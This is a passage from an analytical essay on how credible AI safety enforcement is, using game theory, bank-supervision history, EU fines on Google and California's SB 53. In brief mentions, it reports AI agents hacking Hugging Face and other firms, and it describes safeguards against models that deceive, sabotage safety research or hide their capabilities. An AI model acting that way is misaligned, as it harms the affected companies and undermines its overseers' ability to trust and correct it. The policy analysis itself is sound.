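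The Commission disputed this account, saying that the investigation was ongoing and that it had taken no decision, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission denies that Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič has intervened*. Šefčovič was less categorical, backing the investigation and calling the use of internal procedures "nothing out of the ordinary", according to Crofts (2025), in *Šefčovič says ‘procedures exist for a reason’ after blocking EU’s Google fine*. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the German government on competition, saw the episode as an alarming precedent for the independence of enforcement, according to Foo (2025), in *Google adtech fine on hold as EU awaits lower US car duties*.

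After a four-day delay, the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion on 5 September and ordered it to end its conflicts of interest in advertising (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €2.95 billion over abusive practices in online advertising technology*, 2025). People familiar with the case had told Reuters to expect a modest fine. Trump condemned the decision as "discriminatory" (Tamsut, *European Commission fines Google in ad-tech antitrust case*, 2025), although a US federal judge had ruled in April that Google illegally monopolised some of the same markets.

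The Commission then issued more fines under heavier US pressure. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, and TechInformed reported that the US then threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies. On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google another €890 million under the DMA. The next day Trump announced a formal trade investigation and said he expected a "substantial" tariff on the EU, according to Geo News' *Trump says EU to pay 'very big price' for Google fine* (2026). In October the US again warned that it would not lower tariffs on European steel unless the EU softened DMA enforcement, according to a POLITICO report that Penfrat (2026) shared.

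So the American threats may have changed the timing of these fines and perhaps their size, but did not stop them. The July 2026 fine of about $1 billion was only a quarter of a percent of Alphabet's 2025 revenue, which McNeil puts at $403 billion. In the game's terms, this pattern looks more like the small settlement than forgiveness. The record probably also makes the Commission look firmer than it was, because it includes the fines but not any cases that officials quietly decided not to open.

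The US government also has a commitment problem, because tariffs raise prices for American importers. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank that supported the trade investigation, wrote that the hope had been that an investigation alone would deter the EU, and that the new fine on Google showed the message had "not gotten through". Washington then had to decide whether to carry out its threat. If it imposes the tariffs, the Commission will know that the next fine can be expensive, but may also conclude that it has little left to lose by issuing another, unless the US offers to lift the tariffs in return for leniency.

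This matters for AI because the companies likely to face the first investigations under the AI Act are also American. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission could open cases against OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December 2026, after AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face and three other firms. The US government may find it harder to describe a fine as an attack on American business when the fine is for hacking rather than for search results, but this is a guess.

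### Too big or too many to punish

Economists have found similar problems in lending. The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the term "soft budget constraint" around 1980 to describe state firms in socialist economies. The government covered these firms' losses with subsidies, tax relief or cheap credit. Managers who expected a rescue had little reason to control costs.

*Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) explains why even a lender who cares only about profit may behave this way. Suppose a bank lends 10 to a project without knowing whether it is good. A bad project returns nothing at first, but with another 10 it will be finished and return 13. The bank loses 7 overall, so it would not have funded the project if it had known. But once the first 10 is gone, the bank is better off spending another 10 to get 13. It therefore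 pays, and people with bad projects keep applying because they expect it to.

A regulator can get into the same position. If it has spent a year helping a developer improve a weak safety programme, giving the developer three more months may look better than suing. A developer that expects this extension has less reason to build a good programme from the start. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, lending by many small banks solves the problem. A new bank must provide the second loan and takes part of the return, so the first bank has less reason to monitor the project. The project then earns less, and a second loan is no longer profitable. By analogy, developers might receive fewer extensions if the official who grants them is not the one who spent the year helping the developer.

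A bank is "too big to fail" if its collapse would hurt the rest of the economy so much that the government will rescue it. Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer, in *Too Many to Fail* (2007), showed that smaller banks can get the same protection by failing together. Healthy banks can buy a single failed bank, but when many fail, too few buyers are left, so the government rescues some of the failed banks. Banks that foresee this have a reason to take the same risks as their competitors, which makes a joint failure more likely.

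If one of five similarly sized AI developers skips a required test, the regulator can restrict its model and customers can move to the other four. If all five skip it, restricting all of them would leave customers with no alternative, so the regulator might restrict only one as an example. In the earlier game, each firm would then face a one-in-five chance of losing 30. That expected loss of 6 is less than the gain of 10 from violating, so all five would violate. Restricting two of the five would raise the expected loss to 12 and deter them. This problem would remain even if the regulator had enough evaluators for every case.

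The comparison with banks has limits. Banks owe each other money, so one failure can bring down others, whereas restricting one AI model mostly sends its customers to competitors. Many business customers can switch models fairly quickly if competitors have enough computing capacity. Most importantly, a fine of 3% of turnover does not put a profitable company out of business, so a developer's size protects it mainly against withdrawal of its model and much less against a fine.

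Having only a few developers makes supervision easier, and everyone in the industry will notice when the regulator punishes one company. But it is also easier for five companies than for five thousand to see that the others are skipping a test and to do the same, even without an agreement.

### Officials who want to win cases

The argument that a regulator may back down assumes that punishing a violation would leave the regulator worse off, which is often false. Winning a case against a famous company can advance an official's career. California's Attorney General is elected, and a lawsuit against an unpopular technology company may win votes. An investigation can also show why a safety measure failed, which helps prevent the next accident. And a regulator that expects more cases has a reputation to protect, which can matter more to it than the drawbacks of punishing one firm.

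Some developers may also want enforcement. Laufer and colleagues call regulation a "commitment device" for companies that would all like to invest more in safety but cannot rely on one another to do so. In their model, these companies would even pay for regulation. But the model takes the regulation as given, so it does not address who would hold the regulator to enforcing it.

"The regulator" is also rarely one person. In September 2025 the competition commissioner, Ribera, wanted to fine Google, while the trade commissioner, Šefčovič, wanted to wait. The fine would have been Ribera's first major success against an American technology company, but Šefčovič would have had to deal with any trade war that followed. The costs and benefits in the game therefore depend on who makes the final decision, which is one argument for giving that decision to an independent body.

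### Punishing those who complied

Officials can also punish too much. After a serious accident, the public may demand that somebody be punished, and a politician who replies that the developer did everything the law required may soon lose office. The regulator then gains far more than 5 points by punishing the developer, whether or not the developer broke a rule. As in the patent example, the government asks companies to make an expensive effort, then gains by breaking its promise to them once they have made it.

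Germany's nuclear operators had a similar experience. After the Fukushima disaster in Japan in March 2011, the German government closed eight of the country's 17 reactors within months and set closing dates for the rest. This was a change of energy policy that many Germans had wanted for decades, and the government did not accuse the operators of any violation. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2016 that the operators deserved compensation for part of their losses, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay about €2.4 billion. But a company deciding how much to spend on meeting safety rules would have learned that meeting them did not protect its business.

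A threat works only if companies believe that the regulator won't punish them if they comply. The promise not to punish them, paired with the threat, is called assurance. Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) gives the example of a man with a gun who says, "One more step and I shoot." This stops someone only if they believe that he won't shoot if they stop.

The expected-penalty formula needs one change to take account of this. Let p_v be the chance of punishment for a developer that violates the rule and p_c the chance for one that complies. With G for the gain from violating and F for the loss from punishment, the developer complies if

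F × (p_v − p_c) > G

Suppose F is 30 and G is 10. If violators face a 60% chance of punishment and compliant developers face none, violating adds 18 to the expected penalty. That is more than G, so the developer complies. If public anger then raises the chance to 90% for violators and 70% for compliant developers, the regulator punishes more often, but violating adds only 6. That is less than G, so the developer violates. If the regulator were certain to punish everyone, complying would not reduce the developer's expected penalty at all.

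After the Commission fined it in 2025, Apple said that it had spent hundreds of thousands of engineering hours on complying with the DMA and that the Commission "continues to move the goalposts". Apple had an interest in saying so, and the Commission had found that its changes fell short of the law. Still, European fines would give American companies less reason to comply if those companies stopped believing that complying would spare them. A Commission spokesperson responded to the suspicion that the EU targets American companies by saying, "We don't care who owns a company."

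A regulator can reassure developers without giving them immunity. It can fine one developer for skipping a test and still keep its promise not to punish another that ran the test, missed a danger nobody knew about and then had an accident. To do so, it must be able to tell the two cases apart and be willing to defend the second developer when the public is angry.

Incident reporting depends especially on developers' willingness to share information, because a developer often knows about an incident before anyone outside the company does. A developer that followed the rules and still had an accident will report it promptly if it expects the regulator to treat the report as compliance. If it expects the report to become the main evidence against it, its lawyers will look for reasons it did not have to report the incident.

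## Fixed rules and case-by-case judgement

If a regulator's freedom to forgive makes its threats hard to believe, a legislature can take away some of that freedom. It can write a rule, such as "a developer that releases a model without the required test pays $50 million", which fixes the response to stated circumstances in advance. Or it can grant discretion, which lets the regulator choose a response in each case after learning the facts. Most laws fall between these extremes. For example, Article 101 of the EU's AI Act caps fines but otherwise leaves them to the Commission's judgement.

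Rules address the problem that Kydland and Prescott described, because an official who has no choice cannot give in to temptation. They also make departures visible. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, points out that a government can repeal any rule it makes, so a rule binds the government only if an audience would notice a breach and react in a way that hurts the government. Lohmann compares a man who asks a woman over dinner how she would feel about marrying him with a couple who say yes in church in front of their relatives. The man and woman at dinner can later disagree about what they promised. Similarly, voters notice when a government dismisses the head of the central bank, but only specialists notice when the bank misses a target for the money supply. A law that gave an AI regulator 30 days to open a case would give journalists and rival developers a date to check,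 whereas a duty to respond "appropriately" would not.

The case for discretion is that nobody can list every circumstance in advance. A law about dangerous chatbot answers may not cover an AI agent that breaks into another company's systems during a test. Rules also go out of date, and firms can game them. A developer facing a $50 million fine for skipping a required test could run a token version of it, and an official who could only check whether the test took place would have to accept it.

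A model of exchange rates by Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, gives this trade-off a precise form. A government wants more jobs than the economy normally provides and can create some briefly by devaluing the currency when nobody expects it. Let k stand for the shortfall in jobs, which is the source of the temptation, and σ² for the variance of unpredictable shocks to employment. Let λ be the share of each shock that the government would offset if it were free to act. A permanently fixed exchange rate removes the temptation but also prevents a response to shocks. Rearranging Obstfeld's formulas shows that full discretion works better than the fixed rate only if

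σ² > k² / (1 − λ)

If k is 2 and the government would offset half of each shock, the variance of the shocks has to exceed 8 for discretion to work better than a rule. By analogy, a rule suits violations that are much alike and that officials are tempted to forgive, such as late incident reports. Discretion is more useful when a model shows a dangerous ability that nobody foresaw.

### Rules with an escape clause

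An escape clause lets officials depart from a rule in exceptional circumstances. Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) studies a government that appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. The government can dismiss the banker, but doing so would harm the government. In ordinary times it tolerates decisions it dislikes because dismissal would be worse. In an extreme crisis it would be willing to dismiss the banker, so the banker does what the government wants. The policy therefore stays strict except when strictness would do serious damage.

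A safety regulator could work in a similar way. In the last version of the enforcement game, punishing left the regulator 7 points worse off than forgiving. Suppose a rule requires punishment, but the head of the agency can waive it by publishing the reasons and defending them in parliament, which leaves that official 10 points worse off. In an ordinary case the official punishes, because punishing loses 7 points and a waiver loses 10. The official grants the waiver if withdrawing the model would disable software that hospitals need during a cyberattack, which would lose 60 points. A developer that puts the chance of such an emergency at 2% still expects punishment in 98% of cases.

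The cost of a waiver has to lie between 7 and 60 points. At 5 points the official would waive every penalty, and at 100 points the official would withdraw the model even during the cyberattack. Obstfeld adds that some of the cost has to fall on the official rather than on society, and gives the example of a salary cut.

Expectations can defeat an escape clause even when the cost of using it is set correctly. In Obstfeld's model, workers who expect a devaluation demand higher wages, which raises unemployment and makes the devaluation more attractive to the government. The outcome can be far worse than under a permanently fixed rate. The same could happen with AI developers. Suppose that punishing all five leading developers at once would cost the regulator 40 points, because customers would have nowhere else to go, while granting a waiver costs 10. If each developer expects a waiver and skips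 the test, the regulator prefers to grant the waiver, and the expectation comes true. If each expects punishment, they all run the test and nobody needs a waiver. A law could rule out the bad outcome by stating that the number of violators is not a ground for a waiver.

### Random inspections of Indian factories

The evidence on how well officials use their discretion is mixed. The most favourable comes from *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), which reports an experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The regulator could close a dirty plant or cut off its utilities, but it had too few inspectors to visit every plant as often as the rules required, so its staff chose which ones to inspect.

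*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs such experiments, describes the design. The researchers randomly assigned 481 of 960 highly polluting plants to more frequent inspections and kept the other 479 for comparison. Each plant in the first group was due for one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, for an average of about three visits a year. Officials had no say in which plants received the extra visits.

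The extra visits more than doubled the number of inspections, but plants complied only slightly more. Duflo and colleagues suspected that the extra visits were poorly targeted, because random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits officials chose. To separate the effect of more inspections from the effect of targeting, they modelled a regulator that picks plants using imperfect signs of pollution, and estimated the model using the experiment. They found that half of the plants receive less than one chosen visit a year, while the plants officials expect to be dirtiest may receive ten. In their simulations, the visits officials choose reduce pollution three times more than the same number of random visits.

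That figure depends on the model's assumption that the regulator wants to reduce pollution as much as possible. Discretion would be worth less if inspectors took bribes or spared owners with political connections. Officials had poor information about which plants polluted most, so better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

The experiment measured the value of letting officials choose where to look, but did not test whether they should be free to excuse the violations they find. A law can treat these choices differently, for example by letting the EU's AI Office decide which models and claims to examine but specifying the response in advance if a required test is missing. Because there are few frontier developers, the office's choice of claims probably matters more than its choice of companies. An evaluator who notices an odd test result should be free to spend a month investigating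 it.

### Savings institutions that stayed open

The history of American savings institutions, or thrifts, shows how a supervisor's freedom to forgive can do harm. Thrifts used short-term deposits to fund mortgages that paid a fixed rate for decades. When interest rates soared around 1980, many had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned. A federal fund insured the deposits, and supervisors had to make sure each thrift had enough capital, meaning the value of its assets minus its debts.

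Supervisors chose forbearance instead of enforcing thrifts' capital standards. *The Cost of Buying Time* (Thomson 1993) recounts that they cut the minimum from about 5% of assets to 4% in November 1980 and to 3% in January 1982. They also let thrifts count items as capital that ordinary accounting would exclude, and after 1987 they largely ignored the standards. *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a chapter of a history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), reports that 705 insolvent thrifts with $358 billion in assets were still open in 1985, while the insurance fund had reserves of $4.6 billion. The FDIC counts only 54 failures that year, but 190 in 1988.

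The supervisors had understandable reasons for not closing thrifts. Interest rates might fall, and after 1982 they did, which allowed some thrifts to recover. Thomson also notes that the president and Congress did not want to provide more money for the insurance fund, so supervisors could not have closed hundreds of thrifts.

But most of the troubled thrifts never recovered. Their owners had little left to lose, and insured depositors had no reason to leave, so many thrifts gambled on speculative property loans. In Texas, even solvent thrifts had to pay half a percentage point more for deposits in 1987 than thrifts elsewhere, because insolvent ones were bidding for the same money.

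Thomson cites the economist Philip Bartholomew, who studied 1,130 thrifts and estimated that delay in closing them cost $66 billion in 1990 dollars. Another study, which Thomson co-wrote, followed 952 thrifts that lacked enough capital at the end of 1979. Delay in closing those that failed cost more than twice what it would have cost to deal with all 952 in 1980. One study found that forbearance was not particularly expensive, but most of the research Thomson reviews found large costs.

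Supervisors of ordinary banks had similar habits. *Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined 72 cases of banks struggling to meet capital standards. Supervisors had wide discretion and preferred to work with banks informally, and in about half of the cases the banks neither raised their capital nor corrected the underlying causes. The GAO judged that supervisors could and should have taken stronger action in 37 cases. Banks were more likely to improve when supervisors used their strongest powers, although they may have used these powers on banks that were easier to fix. The GAO recommended "tripwires" that would force supervisors to act when they found specific unsafe practices.

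### Why the capital tripwires came too late in 2008

Later in 1991 Congress passed a law requiring "prompt corrective action". Supervisors had to place each bank in one of five categories according to its capital and act more severely as capital fell. The table shows the 2008 thresholds for one of the ratios they used, capital as a share of total assets.

| Category | Capital ratio | Main consequence |
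|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | Limits on deposits raised through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital and limit its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | The supervisor must demand more, such as new shares, a merger or new managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less | The supervisor must take control of the bank within 90 days |

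The last row lets a supervisor choose another course if it documents why that would work better and the FDIC agrees. Needing a second agency's agreement makes forgiveness harder.

The rules faced their first severe test in the financial crisis that began in 2007. More than 300 banks failed, costing the insurance fund almost $60 billion, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011). Every bank that went through prompt corrective action and then failed caused a loss to the fund. As a share of assets, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had not gone through the process.

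The triggers came late because a bank's reported capital falls only after it records its losses. Suppose a bank has $6 million of capital and $100 million of assets, including $30 million of loans to property developers. House prices fall and the developers run short of cash, but the bank records a loss only once it becomes probable that they will not repay. It first writes off $1 million, which leaves its capital ratio just above 5%, so it still counts as well capitalised, the top category. Six months later it writes off another $5 million and becomes insolvent without having passed through the categories in between.

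The GAO found that a bank's loan quality and supply of ready cash also predicted failure and identified banks that the capital ratios had missed. The Federal Reserve's inspector general likewise concluded that regulators had applied the rules appropriately but that a capital-based framework had inherent limits (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011).

Despite these findings, the law may still have helped. Comparing failed banks leaves out those that raised capital early to stay above a threshold, and regulators told the GAO that the rules had encouraged banks to do so and had made closures more orderly. Supervisors' discretion did not make up for the rules' weaknesses. Supervisors were free to act before capital fell, and more than 80% of the failed banks had been on a watch list, on average for more than a year before they failed. But in many cases supervisors took no enforcement action or waited until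 the final days before failure.

An AI regulator that acted only after a serious incident would have a similar problem, because the incident may come long after the failure that caused it. A missed test or an unexplained change to a safety framework could trigger action earlier. But these signs are less closely tied to harm, so a rule that heavily penalised each one would punish some harmless lapses. The rule could instead require the regulator to open an inquiry and leave the penalty to later judgement.

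### A rule that OpenAI wrote for itself

Under SB 53, the trigger depends on wording the developer chooses. The first public dispute over such wording began in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk category in OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

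According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, the framework requires special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true capabilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had therefore broken Californian law.

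OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the safety report it published with the model had clarified the intent. It also said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, but it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement.

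Under the Midas Project's reading, the risk category alone required the safeguards, so California would only have to prove that they were missing. OpenAI's reading would also require the state to prove that the model had an ability that OpenAI itself cannot measure reliably. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out this ability, because an earlier, less advanced model had led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

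OpenAI's admission that its wording was unclear is more informative than the Midas Project's accusation, because the group campaigns against the company's practices and no court had ruled on its claim. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disputed that the wording was unclear, writing that it "doesn't look ambiguous to me". SB 53 would have let OpenAI rewrite the sentence and publish a justification. If a company can instead explain at each launch what its older promise meant, it has discretion over its own rule and the promise hardly restricts it.

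Precise promises are easier to enforce in court, so developers have a reason to write vague ones. Unless California requires a minimum level of detail, the law puts developers that make more precise promises at a disadvantage. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California has to make early in implementing the law.

Courts could also make vagueness less attractive. American courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but they tend to interpret unclear penal laws in favour of the defendant. A safety framework under SB 53 resembles both, because the defendant wrote it and the state can seek a penalty for breaking it. The usual reason for leniency, that people need fair warning of what the law forbids, is less persuasive when the defendant chose the words.

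The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Confidentiality can protect an investigation and a company that turns out to be innocent, but it also prevents other developers from knowing whether officials accepted OpenAI's reading, lacked evidence or decided to forgive a violation.

### Two models withdrawn without a published standard

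Federal officials were much more forceful in June 2026, but firms could not look up the standard officials were applying. Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions*, an article on the legal website Lawfare. In October the government still had not published the framework behind this system, and it was unclear which models the framework covered and who could see it.

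The framework originated in an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. Reddy (2026) explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order directed national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. Developers could then voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model qualified for the framework. The order stated that it did not authorise any mandatory licensing.

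On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, calls this a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic had to withdraw both models from the public and could not restore them until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, although it had planned to release it to everyone. Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, cites an 8 July Axios report that the administration had approved a broad launch.

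The legal basis for these steps looks weak. Just Security, a law and policy forum, wrote before the withdrawal that the order cited no statute that could support mandatory licensing and that courts would quickly block an attempt to impose it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls export-control law a "strained fit", partly because the administration had in May 2025 rescinded a rule that would have created a control category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic nevertheless withdrew its models within days, so the government could force a withdrawal without first winning in court.

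The episode made the threat of withdrawing a popular American model more believable. Until June, a developer could assume that no government would do this, because too many customers relied on the model. The episode also made other developers more likely to consult the government before a launch. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted the limited release two weeks after the action against Anthropic, although it said that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concludes that the nominally voluntary testing programme had become involuntary preapproval.

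It did much less to make developers meet any particular safety obligation, because they could not tell how far running a test would lower their chance of punishment. Suppose a withdrawal would cost the developer $500 million and skipping a test would save $200 million. Without a published standard, the developer might put the chance of withdrawal at 35% if it skips the test and 30% if it runs it. Skipping the test then saves $200 million and adds only $25 million to the expected loss, so the developer skips it. If the government published what a model had to pass, the chances might be 50% if the developer skips the test and 5% if it runs it. Skipping would then add $225 million to the expected loss, which is more than it saves, so the developer would run the test.

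Doubts about the government's motives further weaken the link to safety. The administration had been in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that this dispute, more than fear of the model, explains the action, and calls the new system "arbitrary" and "post-hoc". Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treats the restriction on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as answering whether the government had singled Anthropic out. The restriction does suggest a wider policy, but it cannot show why officials acted against Anthropic first. Developers that believe the dispute mattered will try to stay on good terms with the White House, which they can do without making their models safer.

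The argument for the government's discretion is serious. No federal rule covered models with these hacking abilities, and Congress would have needed months to write one. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The government could have acted just as quickly and still given developers guidance by publishing its reasons afterwards, without details useful to attackers, and applying the same reasoning to the next model. Some companies seem to want this predictability. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that the policy changes had some in the industry longing for Biden-era regulation.

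### Computing-power thresholds

Predictable rules need a measure that both regulators and developers can check. For frontier AI, legislators have mostly chosen the computing power used in training. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25. Before training begins, developers can estimate how much computing power they will use, and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable.

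Like a capital ratio, however, the figure only approximates the danger legislators care about, and the approximation gets worse with time. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a model as capable as one that needed 10^26 operations in 2025 would need only about 1.3 × 10^25 in 2028, far below California's threshold. Cheaper chips also let more companies cross a fixed threshold with models that are no longer among the most advanced, so a small enforcement staff has more models to supervise.

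Companies can also game a computing-power threshold by training a small model on a larger model's answers, which gives the small model much of the larger one's ability with far fewer operations. Under SB 53, a developer gains nothing by splitting its training into stages, because the law counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning.

The federal order's cyber benchmark would measure a dangerous ability directly. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* describes such a benchmark as the foundation a workable mandatory system would need. Unlike a count of operations, the benchmark can produce a result only once a model exists. Keeping the benchmark classified makes it harder for developers to train a model to score just below the limit, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials treat two similar models alike.

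Because a fixed threshold can become outdated, the AI Act allows exceptions in both directions. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model does not. The Commission can also change the threshold itself, whereas in California a state department reviews the definitions each year but only the legislature can amend them. Mistakes do fairly little harm when a threshold only decides which models receive scrutiny, because the developer of a harmless model above the line mainly has extra paperwork. A rule that banned every model trained with more than 10^25 operations would do much more damage when it was wrong, and officials would soon face pressure to waive it.

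## How regulators earn a reputation for enforcing

In the one-shot game, the regulator forgave the developer because punishing it would have left the regulator 7 points worse off. A regulator that expects more cases also has to consider what other developers will conclude from this one. A fine that makes them comply can be worth imposing even if it leaves the regulator worse off in this case. Economists call a sanction's effect on other firms general deterrence. General deterrence depends on the regulator's enforcement reputation, which is how likely firms think it is to enforce, based on its past conduct.

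### When future compliance pays for a punishment today

Suppose the game repeats with no fixed end. Developers comply as long as the regulator has punished every past violation, but once it forgives one, they all violate from then on. Let k be the net cost of punishing today and H the harm from each violation. Let δ be the weight, between 0 and 1, that the regulator gives to the next occasion compared with the present one. Punishing costs k now and prevents a harm of H on every later occasion, so the regulator punishes if

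k < δH + δ²H + δ³H + … = δH / (1 − δ)

In the earlier game k was 7 and H was 40, so the condition holds if δ is above 7/47, or about 0.15. A regulator that cares a fifth as much about the next case as about this one will punish, so its threat, which was empty in a single encounter, becomes credible. The weight δ is lower if the regulator is impatient, if the next case is years away or if the officials expect to have left by then.

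Robert Barro and David Gordon used this reasoning to explain inflation in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (1983). In their model, a central bank's concern for its reputation can partly replace a formal rule.

In 1986 Barro pointed out two problems with this account. First, it works only if there is no known last case. A regulator has no reason to build a reputation in its last case, so developers violate the rules in that case whatever happened before. Punishing a violation in the second-last case is then pointless too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier case. Second, the account allows more than one outcome. If developers expected forgiveness regardless of the regulator's record, punishing one of them would not deter the rest, so the regulator would have no reason to punish.

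### How a soft regulator passes for a tough one

Selten illustrated the unravelling with a chain store that faces a possible competitor in each of its towns in turn. A price war in the first town might frighten off competitors elsewhere, but backward induction implies that the store never starts one. Economists call this the chain-store paradox because they expect a real company to fight.

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) resolved the chain-store paradox by assuming that competitors see a small chance that the store enjoys price wars. Applied to enforcement, the model has tough regulators, who would rather penalize a violation than let it go, and soft regulators, who would rather let it go. Firms cannot see which type they face. Because a tough regulator penalizes every violation, a soft one that lets even one go reveals its type, and every later firm then breaks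 the rules. To avoid this, the soft regulator imitates the tough one until few cases remain.

Let p be the developers' belief that the regulator is tough, and n the number of occasions left, including the current one. With G and F again standing for the gain from violating and the loss from punishment, Kreps and Wilson's solution implies that a developer complies if

p > (G / F)ⁿ

On the last occasion, only a tough regulator punishes, so the expected penalty must exceed the gain to deter a firm. When more occasions remain, a firm can be deterred by a much weaker belief that the regulator is tough. The table uses the earlier figures, a gain of 10 and a loss of 30.

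| Occasions left | Belief needed to deter a violation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 11% |
| 3 | 3.7% |
| 5 | 0.4% |
| 7 | 0.05% |

Suppose 20 developers face the regulator in turn, and they think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is tough. The first 14 comply. The fifteenth breaks the rule, and a soft regulator then chooses partly at random whether to punish or forgive. If it forgives, the last five developers also break the rule. Punishing one of them would not make the others comply, because they already know the regulator is soft.

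During the first 14 encounters, the regulator has no violation to punish. A record without fines can therefore mean either that firms fear the regulator or that the regulator is inactive. An outsider can't tell which without knowing whether firms were complying.

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts reached a similar result in a 1982 companion paper, with more institutional detail. Kreps and Wilson also report an observation by Milgrom which, applied to regulators, implies that a soft regulator may still punish early violations even if every firm knows it is soft, as long as each firm is unsure whether the others know. AI developers could therefore hear from their lobbyists that an official dislikes confrontation and still have reason to expect a fine.

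Backus and Driffill (1985) applied the model to economic policy in *Inflation and Reputation*. A government tempted to create inflation behaves for a time like one that never would, and gives in only towards the end. Their analysis also explains why a government that really wants to reduce inflation may cause a recession, even if prices can adjust freely. The public does not yet believe the government and keeps planning for high inflation. A new and tough AI regulator might likewise have to bring several expensive cases before developers believed it, so violations in its first years would not prove that it was weak.

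### What firms learn from one case

In Kreps and Wilson's model, a single pardon reveals that a regulator is soft. In practice, tough regulators sometimes pardon violations, for instance because their staff are busy, and soft ones sometimes punish them. Firms therefore have to update their beliefs gradually, by amounts they can calculate with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

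Suppose developers think there is a 30% chance that the regulator is tough. Tough regulators punish 90% of violations and soft ones 20%. Before any case, the chance that the regulator is tough and punishes is 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27, and the chance that it is soft and punishes is 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14. After seeing a punishment, developers put the chance that it is tough at

0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14) = 0.66

If the regulator forgives instead, the two figures are 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03 and 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56, and the belief becomes

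0.03 / (0.03 + 0.56) = 0.05

| | Before any case | After one punishment | After one forgiven violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the regulator is tough | 30% | 66% | 5% |
| Expected chance of punishment next time | 41% | 66% | 24% |

The developer in the earlier game complies if it thinks the chance of punishment is above one third. It would have complied before the first case, but not after a single pardon.

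Forgiveness changes the belief that a regulator is tough more than punishment does, because it is stronger evidence. A soft regulator is 8 times as likely as a tough one to forgive, while a tough regulator is 4.5 times as likely as a soft one to punish. It takes two punishments in a row to restore the belief. The first raises it from 5% to 19%, and the second raises it to 52%.

The asymmetry depends on these numbers and can reverse. If tough regulators had the staff to punish only 60% of violations, and soft ones punished 5%, one punishment would raise firms' belief that the regulator is tough from 30% to 84%, while one forgiven violation would lower it from 30% to only 15%. Where punishment is rare, seeing one changes firms' beliefs much more than seeing another violation forgiven.

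### Fines on American paper mills

Water pollution in the United States is a good place to look for this effect because regulators punish few violations and large plants must report their discharges every month, which lets researchers see the violations that go unpunished. *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied 217 large pulp and paper mills under 23 state and federal authorities. Between 1988 and 1996, the mills committed 423 violations, and the authorities imposed 24 fines averaging $48,000.

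Shimshack and Ward estimated how likely mills were to break their limits in the year after a fine in their state, and how likely they would have been without it. Their model accounted for inspections, production and each mill's past behaviour. One fine reduced the probability of a violation across the state by about 64% through the regulator's reputation alone. Including the fined mill's own extra response raised the reduction to 67%, so the other mills reacted almost as strongly as the one fined. In the second year, the reputation effect fell to about 27%.

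The authorities also issued 44 formal orders and notices without a fine, and these had no detectable effect on compliance. An additional inspection improved compliance much less than an additional fine did.

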